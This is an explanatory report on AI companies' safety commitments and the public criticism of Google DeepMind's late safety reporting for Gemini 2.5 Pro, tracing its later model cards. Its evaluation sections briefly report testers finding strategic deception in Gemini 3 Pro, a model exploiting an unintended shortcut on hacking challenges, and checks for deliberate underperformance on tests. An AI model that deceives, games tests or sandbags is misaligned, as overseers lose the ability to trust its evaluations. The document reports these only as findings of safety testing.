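# Public criticism from rival researchers and legislators as pressure on AI developers that lag on safety

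## What AI companies promised, and how to judge their response to criticism

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. Much of this began voluntarily, but from 2023 many of the companies also made promises about it to governments. In 2025, two developers drew public criticism for falling short. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing its model Grok 4 in July without a safety report. British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking an international promise over its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, an account of that release by the campaign group PauseAI, dates the model's public release to 25 March 2025 and Google's first safety report on it to 16 April.

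Both are cases of named criticism, which is public criticism that identifies the company and the conduct at fault. Its usual target is a lagging developer, a company that builds models near the leading edge but tests, reports or restricts them less than its main competitors do at the time. Such criticism can lead to a safer product, or to a late document that changes nothing for users. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a few definitions and a close look at what the companies had signed.

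### Documents, tests and safeguards

In a model card, which some companies call a "system card", a developer describes one model or a small family of models, along with the safety tests and their results. A safety framework is a company's published policy, across its models, on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. xAI called its 2025 version the Risk Management Framework.

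Most frameworks rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some are sets of questions written by biologists, and others are trials that measure how much access to the model helps a novice. The developer sets a threshold in advance, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer promises to add stronger protections or hold the model back.

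Frameworks differ in how much of this they contain. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks on nine elements. Google DeepMind's had all nine. xAI's had six, lacking conditions for halting development, a plan for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, and a schedule for testing.

Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a released model: trained refusals, input and output filters, account monitoring, and access limits. They act on users' requests, such as one for help with a nerve agent, whereas an evaluation measures what the model could do without safeguards. A company can therefore publish a thorough model card for a model with weak filters, or run good filters and publish nothing. Outsiders can test safeguards directly with jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model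 answer a request it should refuse), but they have no similarly direct way to check an evaluation that a company ran in private.

Frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The standard was high, since a company that copied every competitor's best practice would still have scored only 54%. The wording is a bigger problem for critics than the scores. The paper found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as pausing development, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise worded that way.

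### The White House commitments

AI companies made their first major set of promises to a government on 21 July 2023. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* records that the White House secured voluntary commitments that day from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, but xAI never did.

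The eight commitments ranged from internal and external red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave before the public can) to watermarking AI-generated images. The sixth was to report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, and safety evaluations. The companies that signed in July made these commitments for models more powerful than any then on the market, while those that signed in September made them for models more powerful than their own best. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

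Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken verbatim from the text, and gave a point only where a company's own public documents showed that it had met the indicator by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

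The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Google scored 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, which they received for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

Some scores may be too low, because a company could have kept a promise without publishing proof, and only the sixth commitment required anyone to publish. Others are too high, because several companies received full marks for watermarking when they make no images or audio to watermark. The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anybody's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers already followed these practices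 before they signed. They did establish that, less than three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were implementing them.

### The Seoul commitments

The Google case concerns a later promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Google and xAI, agreed to at the AI Seoul Summit. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) dates the summit to 21–22 May 2024, though some press reports of the letter to Google wrongly give February 2024. A 7 February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added further signatories, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

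The only firm deadline was for safety frameworks. The original signatories promised to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, but many did not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework in November 2025. The signatories missing from METR's list of published frameworks are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

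Two of the eight commitments matter most for the dispute over Gemini, and much depends on their exact wording, quoted here from AGORA's database copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under commitment I, companies will "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments. Under commitment VIII, they will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" and academics take part in assessing the risks of their models.

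The commitments are qualified in ways that limit what companies must do. Commitment I obliges a company to assess a model before release but sets no date for telling the public. Commitment VII calls for public transparency, also without a date, and exempts disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies are asked only to consider outside safety testing, by a government body or independent organisation, where appropriate. The text also defines a company's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Google's is the United States, so the text does not plainly oblige Google to give a model to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models.

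Commitment VIII requires a company to say whether outsiders took part, although the words "if at all" allow it to answer that none did. PauseAI made roughly the same distinction, accusing Google of violating the "spirit" of commitment I and of breaking commitment VIII outright. There was no penalty in either case, and no body was responsible for ruling on complaints.

### Binding duties in Europe and California

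Legal duties arrived only after both releases. In the European Union, the AI Act's obligations for providers of the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta refused to sign any of it. A company that does not sign the Code must still meet the Act's obligations and demonstrate compliance some other way.

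The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories of its safety chapter to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted safety framework, and a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days for the full report if the company has submitted an interim version and the office believes it is acting in good faith. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also cut sensitive commercial information from it. A developer could therefore comply fully with the code without publishing anything for rival researchers or British MPs to read.

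Companies can be penalised for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the Code. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, and says it prefers to start with technical talks with companies. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

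California's SB 53 comes closer to what critics of Google and xAI had been asking for. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The full duties in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report, which can be a model card, "before, or concurrently with" the release of each new frontier model. It must summarise their assessments of catastrophic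 risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The law is limited in its scope, penalties and standards. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control, so most everyday harms fall outside the risk summaries. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company under the full duties. An earlier draft set a $10 million maximum and required independent audits from 2030; the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists both among the provisions that lawmakers gave up to meet opposition. According to the same analysis, the law prescribes no particular standard for the disclosures.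 A large developer must publish on time and follow its own framework, but it decides how demanding that framework is.

### Rivals and legislators as critics

Researchers at a competing company know how these tests work, what they cost and what the rest of the industry does, so they can spot an omission that a newspaper reader would miss. Their employers also gain when a competitor loses customers or trust. Safety work costs money, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of AI governance, argues that when one laboratory lowers its standards, the market pushes the others to follow. A company that pays for testing therefore has a less cynical commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for it too. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with either motive. A commercial motive does not make a criticism false, particularly when anyone can check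 whether a model card exists, but it gives the target an easy reply.

Legislators usually lack technical knowledge and tend to argue from a document that the company signed. Their advantage is public standing and, sometimes, the power to turn a complaint into a legal requirement. California's lawmakers included a finding in SB 53 that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and then made reporting compulsory. Individual members of the British Parliament cannot impose such a requirement by signing a letter, but they can embarrass a company and press ministers to act.

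### Four questions for each case

Whichever kind of critic speaks up, four questions help to separate a lasting change in safeguards from a late document.

1. Did the company publish a document? This is the easiest demand to meet and the easiest to verify. A card that comes out after millions of people have begun using the model can still inform them, though it can no longer inform the decision to release.

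2. Did later models get one on time? "On time" means by the day the public can first use the model, whatever label ("preview", "experimental") the company puts on it. SB 53 complicates the answer for large developers from January 2026, because a punctual card may then owe more to the Attorney General than to any critic.

3. Did safeguards change in a way outsiders could confirm? A company's statement that it has strengthened its filters is a claim. Confirmation comes from outside testing, from jailbreaks that used to work and now fail, or from a restriction that ordinary users can see for themselves.

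4. Did the change last? Companies write their own frameworks and can rewrite them. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker between versions without a clear justification, so a promise made under pressure needs checking again at the next release, when the critics may have moved on.

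## The British parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind over Gemini 2.5 Pro

### A release without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "Experimental". PauseAI calls it arguably the most capable model any company had released by then, and anyone could use it for free. Google advertised the model's lead on industry benchmarks and published nothing about safety tests.

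The first complaint came within days, from the weekly AI newsletter Transformer. *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement, and that Google, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta, had not published a model card. The article cited the White House commitments as well as the Seoul ones, and also raised a practical concern. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed better than those models, and outsiders could not tell whether Google had checked it for the same danger.

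A Google spokesperson told *Fortune* on 2 April that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was "experimental". Doshi said that Google limits such releases, uses feedback from them to improve the model, and publishes a model card at the production launch. But this release was not very limited. TIME later reported that Google had already rolled the model out to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, and had posted on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

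*Fortune* also asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google had shared earlier generations of Gemini with UK AISI, so confirming that it had done so again would have been unremarkable. The spokesperson's statement did not address the question, and on 9 April Nolan and Kahn reported that this silence might itself be a breach of the Seoul commitments.

### Two model cards

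The first safety document came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) runs to seven numbered pages and a cover, most of them about architecture, hardware and benchmark scores. The safety results fill one small table of automated tests, which compares the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's content policies fell by 3.6 percentage points for text and by 4.2 points for questions about images. Google said the main safety limitations were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did.

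Google listed the evaluations under its safety framework among the tests it had run, but gave no results from them and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". It did not mention outside testers.

Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported reactions the next day. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished testing its best model before releasing it, or had finished and now had a policy of withholding results until the full launch. A Google spokesperson replied that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

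On 28 April Google replaced the short card with a substantive 17-page safety report. A 9 May revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) preserves its contents and covers both the March model and an updated version released in May. Google's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections, and Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of them. On biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gave more accurate and detailed answers than its predecessors but could not reliably get a user through the hardest steps.

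The cybersecurity results were more concerning. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March model solved 6 of the 8 easy ones, 11 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones. It remained below the critical level for helping attackers, but it crossed the "alert threshold" that Google sets well below that level as an early warning. Google wrote that a model released in the next few months might reach the critical level, so it was testing more often and speeding up its protections. For the first month, the public used the model with no way of knowing that it had crossed the alert threshold.

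The longer card also contained Google's first acknowledgement of "third party external testers", in the part about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google did not name the testers or report their results. It ran no open-ended tests of its own on chemical weapons and noted that the outside testers covered chemistry, so the card contained no open-ended results on chemical weapons.

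### From a protest to an open letter

PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, took up the case with a protest on 30 June outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, written for the local paper, describes the mock trial of the company that they staged there. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) sets out three demands in the same words that the parliamentarians signed two months later. It also states the group's larger aim of a moratorium, but that day the protesters asked Google only to keep the promises it had already made.

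At about the same time, the British government was asked twice in Parliament about Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists a written question of 24 June on whether the technology secretary would discuss that compliance with Google. It also lists a question dated 2 July on what assessment the secretary had made of compliance for Gemini 2.5 Pro in particular. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, gave the same answer to both. Clark said that the government expected signatories to "stand by their agreements", that UK AISI was in regular discussions with Google DeepMind, and that ministers welcomed the company's latest safety framework, but did not say whether Google had complied.

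PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, came out on 29 August. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign it. The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", and made three demands:

1. Google should define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
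2. It should publish a timeline for when it will release safety reports on all future models.
3. For each model, it should state which government agencies and independent organisations take part in testing, and exactly when they do so.

All three requests concern disclosure. The signatories did not ask Google to strengthen a filter, delay a release or withdraw the model, so Google could have accepted every request and told the public more about its safeguards without changing them. A clear timetable for outside testing could still have had an indirect effect, since a company that must disclose that its model had no outside testing before launch has a reason to arrange some.

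The letter is unfair to Google on one point. It describes a "minimal" model card that appeared a month after release but leaves out the 17-page version, which PauseAI's own timeline includes.

### Who signed

Press reports spoke of 60 "lawmakers" or "parliamentarians", and readers could easily have taken this to mean 60 MPs. The list on the letter's page now has 63 names:

| Office | Signatories |
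|---|---|
| Members of the House of Commons (MPs) | 14 |
| Peers in the House of Lords | 20 |
| Bishops | 2 |
| Members of the Scottish Parliament | 10 |
| Members of the Welsh Senedd | 7 |
| Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 |

The difference between 60 and 63 comes from late signatures. In a newsletter the following month, PauseAI gave the total as 60 and said another MP had signed that week. The page kept its date of 29 August as the list grew, so the other two names were probably also added later.

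The signatories came from more than ten parties and included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. That range of support is impressive for a complaint about a model card, but the letter is weaker as a threat of legislation. Only 14 of the 650 members of the House of Commons signed, about 2%, and eight of them were the entire Commons membership of two small parties, the Greens and Plaid Cymru. Another 27 signatories sat in the legislatures in Edinburgh, Cardiff or Belfast, and the government department that runs UK AISI is not accountable to those bodies.

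### What Google told the press

Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson added that Google's models go through rigorous safety checks during development, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception.

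*Fortune* had failed to get this answer in April, and it sounded like a full rebuttal. Google gave more detail to TIME, which had the letter before publication. It confirmed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but it had given UK AISI the model only after the release on 25 March.

That detail changes the meaning of the statement, because a reader told that a government institute checks a model during its development would assume that the institute saw it before the public did. UK AISI's work could still have influenced the May version or the final one, but testing after release cannot inform the decision to release. Such testing is a normal part of the institute's work. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces an answer of 28 October 2025 in which a minister explained that the institute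 tests models both before and after deployment, in voluntary collaboration with developers.

TIME did not report when the three named organisations got the model, so it is unclear whether they had it before 25 March. It also reported no answer about the American institute, which *Fortune* had asked about too.

### The clear breach

The stronger charge concerns commitment VIII, the promise to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. For five months, the public could not tell from what Google disclosed whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not mention outsiders in the first card, referred to anonymous testers in the second, and did not answer when journalists asked directly. PauseAI adds that the further technical reports Google published up to June did not settle the question.

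Google could argue in its defence that the commitments, in AGORA's copy, set no deadline for the explanation and don't require a company to name its testers or report on them model by model. The lack of a deadline might excuse the 22 days before the first card, but it is a poor excuse for leaving a direct question unanswered until late August. And although "third party external testers" may be enough to cover private contractors, a company explaining how governments are involved has to say whether they are involved.

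No one else was likely to provide the missing information. In a January 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the British government does not give "a running commentary" on which models UK AISI has tested or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. UK AISI tries to publish results where it can, but until it does, the public depends on the developer for this information, which is presumably why commitment VIII puts the duty on companies.

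Google's answer to TIME partly remedied this breach, but a user who looked up the model card would not have found it there.

### What counts as deployment

Commitment I is harder to judge, because it requires a risk assessment before deployment and the Seoul text does not define deployment.

Doshi's explanation implied that deployment meant the production launch, which would have given Google until the summer to finish its assessment and made the spring documents early. The signatories took deployment to mean the day the public could first use the model, which put the deadline at 25 March. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, illustrated their view for TIME with the example of a carmaker that sells a vehicle and asks drivers to report when the brakes fail.

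Google's own documents make its position difficult to defend. Doshi described an experimental period in which the company improves a model before documenting it. But the performance figures in the 16 April card, for what Google by then called the "Preview", came from the model it had released on 25 March. In the May revision, Google relabelled that model "Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from the newer version. The model stayed the same between March and April while its label changed, so nothing about the model itself explains why Google could not have published the same card three weeks earlier.

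Commitment I is about assessment, and the model card's late publication does not prove that Google assessed the model late. Google maintained from the start that it had tested the model before release, and repeated this in the April card. It is unclear whether those tests covered dangerous capabilities. In the May revision, Google wrote that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. This confidence rests on Google's alert thresholds, which it sets low enough to assume that if one model stays under them, the models it develops before the next round of tests will stay under the critical levels. On that logic, Google could release a new model first and run the full set of dangerous-capability tests afterwards.

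Google did not date those tests in either version, so readers cannot tell whether it did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April, Google described its evaluations as taking place "prior to release" and listed the framework tests among them. In May, it dropped that phrase and moved the framework tests to their own section. The change may only be editing, but it does not rule out Bankston's first explanation, that testing was unfinished when the public got the model.

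Even if Google did rely on the older tests, it could argue that a forecast based on Gemini 2.0 is a form of risk assessment. That argument would be weak for a model that then crossed an alert threshold, since the forecast depends on capabilities not jumping between tests. But it is not obviously false, because the model stayed below the critical level.

Commitment I also protects Google by qualifying outside evaluations with the words "as appropriate". In a report on the OECD's transparency website, Google treats this as its own decision, saying it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to tell how close a model is to a critical level. Giving UK AISI the model late was therefore compatible with the wording of commitment I. But it fits badly with the purpose of the institute, which the British government set up partly to examine models before their public release,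 and Google's past cooperation made the delay more noticeable.

### Why the critics chose Google

Some people in the AI safety community disliked the letter. They argued that Google published more about its dangerous-capability tests than almost any competitor, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. There was good evidence for this. Meta's model card for Llama 4, released that April, was about as short as Google's first one, but Google published a longer card within two weeks. xAI released Grok 4 in July with no safety report. Google's safety framework was also among the most complete that METR compared.

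OpenAI's record was mixed too. It published the safety report for Deep Research, its research tool, 22 days after the February release, the same delay as for Google's first card. It declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Google therefore lagged only in the narrow sense that in spring 2025 it was slower to document a flagship model than OpenAI, which published its report on o3 and o4-mini the day it released them.

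Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations, but had focused on Google because it was close by. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British politicians could address a local company and protesters could gather outside its offices. Defenders of the letter added that the public could learn something new from criticism of Google, because it had a fairly good reputation on safety and few people knew that it had slipped, while Meta and xAI already had bad reputations. These are sensible reasons for a small campaign, but they make the choice of target a poor guide to which company was behaving worst.

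Critics also objected to the timing that the signatories wanted. They argued that if companies must publish on the day of release, their safety staff may rush the evaluations or neglect more useful work, and that a deadline a month later might produce better reports. Some also thought that public release was the wrong moment to focus on, because they expected most of the danger to come from models that companies use internally. The letter's supporters answered that Google had promised to assess its models before deployment, and that the late report mattered mainly as a sign that it had not done so thoroughly. They thought that if Google wanted an extra month, it should have asked for one when it signed the commitment.

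### What changed by early September

Google had published both model cards at least four months before the letter, so the parliamentarians could not have prompted either. The journalists and policy experts who complained in March and April are more likely to have had an influence, though this is not certain. Google was already promising a report on 2 April, a week before *Fortune* published its story, and it announced in the 16 April card that more was coming. The criticism may have sped up publication or made the second card longer, but Google has not said that it did. Google also accelerated its work on protections against cyberattacks that spring, and it gave its own test results as the reason.

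The letter can be credited with less, and its gains came through a journalist's questions. By the end of 29 August, the public knew that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, that it had received the model only after release, and that three other named testers had been involved. Google had withheld all of this in April. These disclosures met part of the third demand, for a single model.

Google did not meet the first two demands, which were to accept the signatories' definition of deployment and to publish a timeline for future reports. Its spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company stood by its existing testing and reporting. PauseAI celebrated the signatures and the coverage in TIME in its September newsletter, but reported no concession from Google.

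## Google's safety reporting after the letter

The signatories of the August 2025 letter asked Google to change its disclosure in three ways. Google's later flagship releases show how far it complied, although the first improvement came four weeks before the letter.

### A punctual card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for paying subscribers. This version of Gemini 2.5 tests several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated the same day, includes full results from the dangerous-capability evaluations, which Google had left out of its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

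The results were more worrying than those for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. It relied heavily on 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company, who played through attacks by someone with few resources. They estimated that at some stages the model gave substantially more help than web searches. Google released the model with extra protections.

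The card is weaker on outside testing. Google wrote that it worked with "a small set of specialist independent groups" but did not name them. It released the model before these groups had finished, with only interim results on weapons and cyberattacks and with tests for deceptive behaviour still under way.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro, its first flagship model after the letter, on 18 November 2025. Developers got it as a "preview", a label Google had also used in the spring, but this time Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* with the model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month, covered dangerous capabilities.

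The model reached none of Google's critical levels, but it crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's existing set, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google disclosed that the model had found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but counted both as successes to be cautious. Google had also developed 13 harder challenges with an outside company, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack, and the model could not finish any of them.

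Google also published outside testers' findings in each area, including some unflattering ones. The testers reported a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances, and rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels. On chemical and biological weapons, they found that the model could save trained users time but gave less skilled users little help. They had tested an earlier version of the model, but Google argued that this did not matter because its own tests had shown no material change in capability since then.

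Gemini 3 Pro's biological results are hard to compare with Deep Think's because Google changed the standard in between. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released on 22 September, redefined the critical level. Previously, a model reached that level if it could substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Under the new definition, it must give attackers enough help in set scenarios to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some biology benchmarks but stayed below the alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed.

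Google said the new framework better reflects real-world harm. That may be right, since a model can answer laboratory questions well without being able to help a novice carry out an attack, and Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro offered little beyond what was already on the web. But outsiders cannot check how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the new definition.

### A shorter account of Gemini 3.1 Pro

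Google was less forthcoming about its next flagship. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) describes the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the tests under its safety framework but published only a quick summary of the results. According to that summary, the model had crossed no new alert thresholds. Google reported gains in AI research and in abilities that could help a model evade human control, but said the model was too inconsistent to reach the critical levels.

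In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* web page, which collects the company's full safety reports, still listed one only for Gemini 3 Pro. A shorter report is defensible for an upgrade that crosses no new thresholds, but readers then have to take Google's word that the model was too inconsistent, because they cannot see the scores behind that judgement.

### Gemini 4

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced Google's model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP story in Digital Journal, reported that Google was withholding it from the public for the time being. Google first gave access to cybersecurity specialists it had vetted through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that they got the model without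 its usual guardrails. Such a head start gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Google said that Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide.

On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for everyone, in a second post about Argon. Two hours later Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that month, gives the full account in more than 90 pages. It has separate parts on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google also examined whether the model had recognised the weapons tests as tests and deliberately underperformed.

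A stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed within weeks. Google announced it on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and released it to consumers and businesses on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), the same 13-day gap as for Argon. It is less clear what Google published about Carbon's dangerous capabilities, and when.

The table covers the four releases with better-documented safety reporting. "Unclear" does not mean that Google failed to do something.

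| Model | First public access | Model card or equivalent | Dangerous-capability report | Outside testers named | UK AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | Full results in the card | None in the card | Unclear |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | With the release | Separate report, November 2025 | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, in blog posts only | Yes, according to Google |
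| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | February 2026 | Summary only | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Full report, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

### A definition of deployment

Google partly met the first demand, to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. The Deep Think model card said that Google "regularly" tested its most powerful models, along with any model that looked like an exceptional advance. This practice still let Google rely on test results from an older model, as it may have done for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

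By the time of the Gemini 3 report, Google had changed its rule to run its specialised tests for the "first external deployment" of each new frontier model. On any ordinary reading, that includes a public preview. Google also used the results to decide that Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable to deploy, so at least the main tests must have come before the release.

This is close to what the signatories wanted, but Google did not define the phrase. It also kept discretion over upgrades, which get a further risk assessment only if Google sees "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The letter is one possible cause of the change, and the EU Code of Practice, which Google had signed that summer, is another. The Gemini 3 report uses the Code's terms "systemic risk" and "risk acceptance criteria".

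### A timetable for reports

Google did not meet the second demand. It came closest to giving a timetable before the letter, when it promised in the 16 April 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that reports on dangerous capabilities would appear "at regular cadences". Google removed that sentence from the introduction when it revised the card on 9 May. The revised card still included a promise of one technical report per model family, with the next to follow once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. Google decides when that happens, and the promise relied on the distinction between preview and full launch that the signatories objected to.

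In the introductions to the Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro cards, Google says only that it may update its cards "from time-to-time" and gives no schedule.

Google has done more safety reporting than it has publicly committed to. It published full dangerous-capability results on launch day for Deep Think and in the month of release for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, so users of those models did not have to wait as long as users did in spring 2025. But critics have no public commitment to hold Google to when it publishes less, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

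### Named testers, with dates

The third demand was for Google to say which governments and organisations had tested each model, and exactly when. Google partly met this demand for Gemini 3. It wrote in the launch post that it had given UK AISI early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google DeepMind (2025) named the three companies again on 11 December, when it announced an expanded partnership with UK AISI.

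Google had given TIME the same three names in August, when the magazine asked about the letter, but this time it volunteered them. This change is the most likely to be a lasting effect of the letter, though Google has not said that the letter prompted it. Giving UK AISI early access was also an improvement on Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it may only have been a return to the company's older practice.

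The Gemini 3 safety report identifies the outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell how many there were or which organisation made which finding. Readers can easily guess that the finding on deception came from Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for it, but they should not have to guess. There may be good reasons to protect people who test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, but those reasons hardly apply to companies that Google had already named on its blog.

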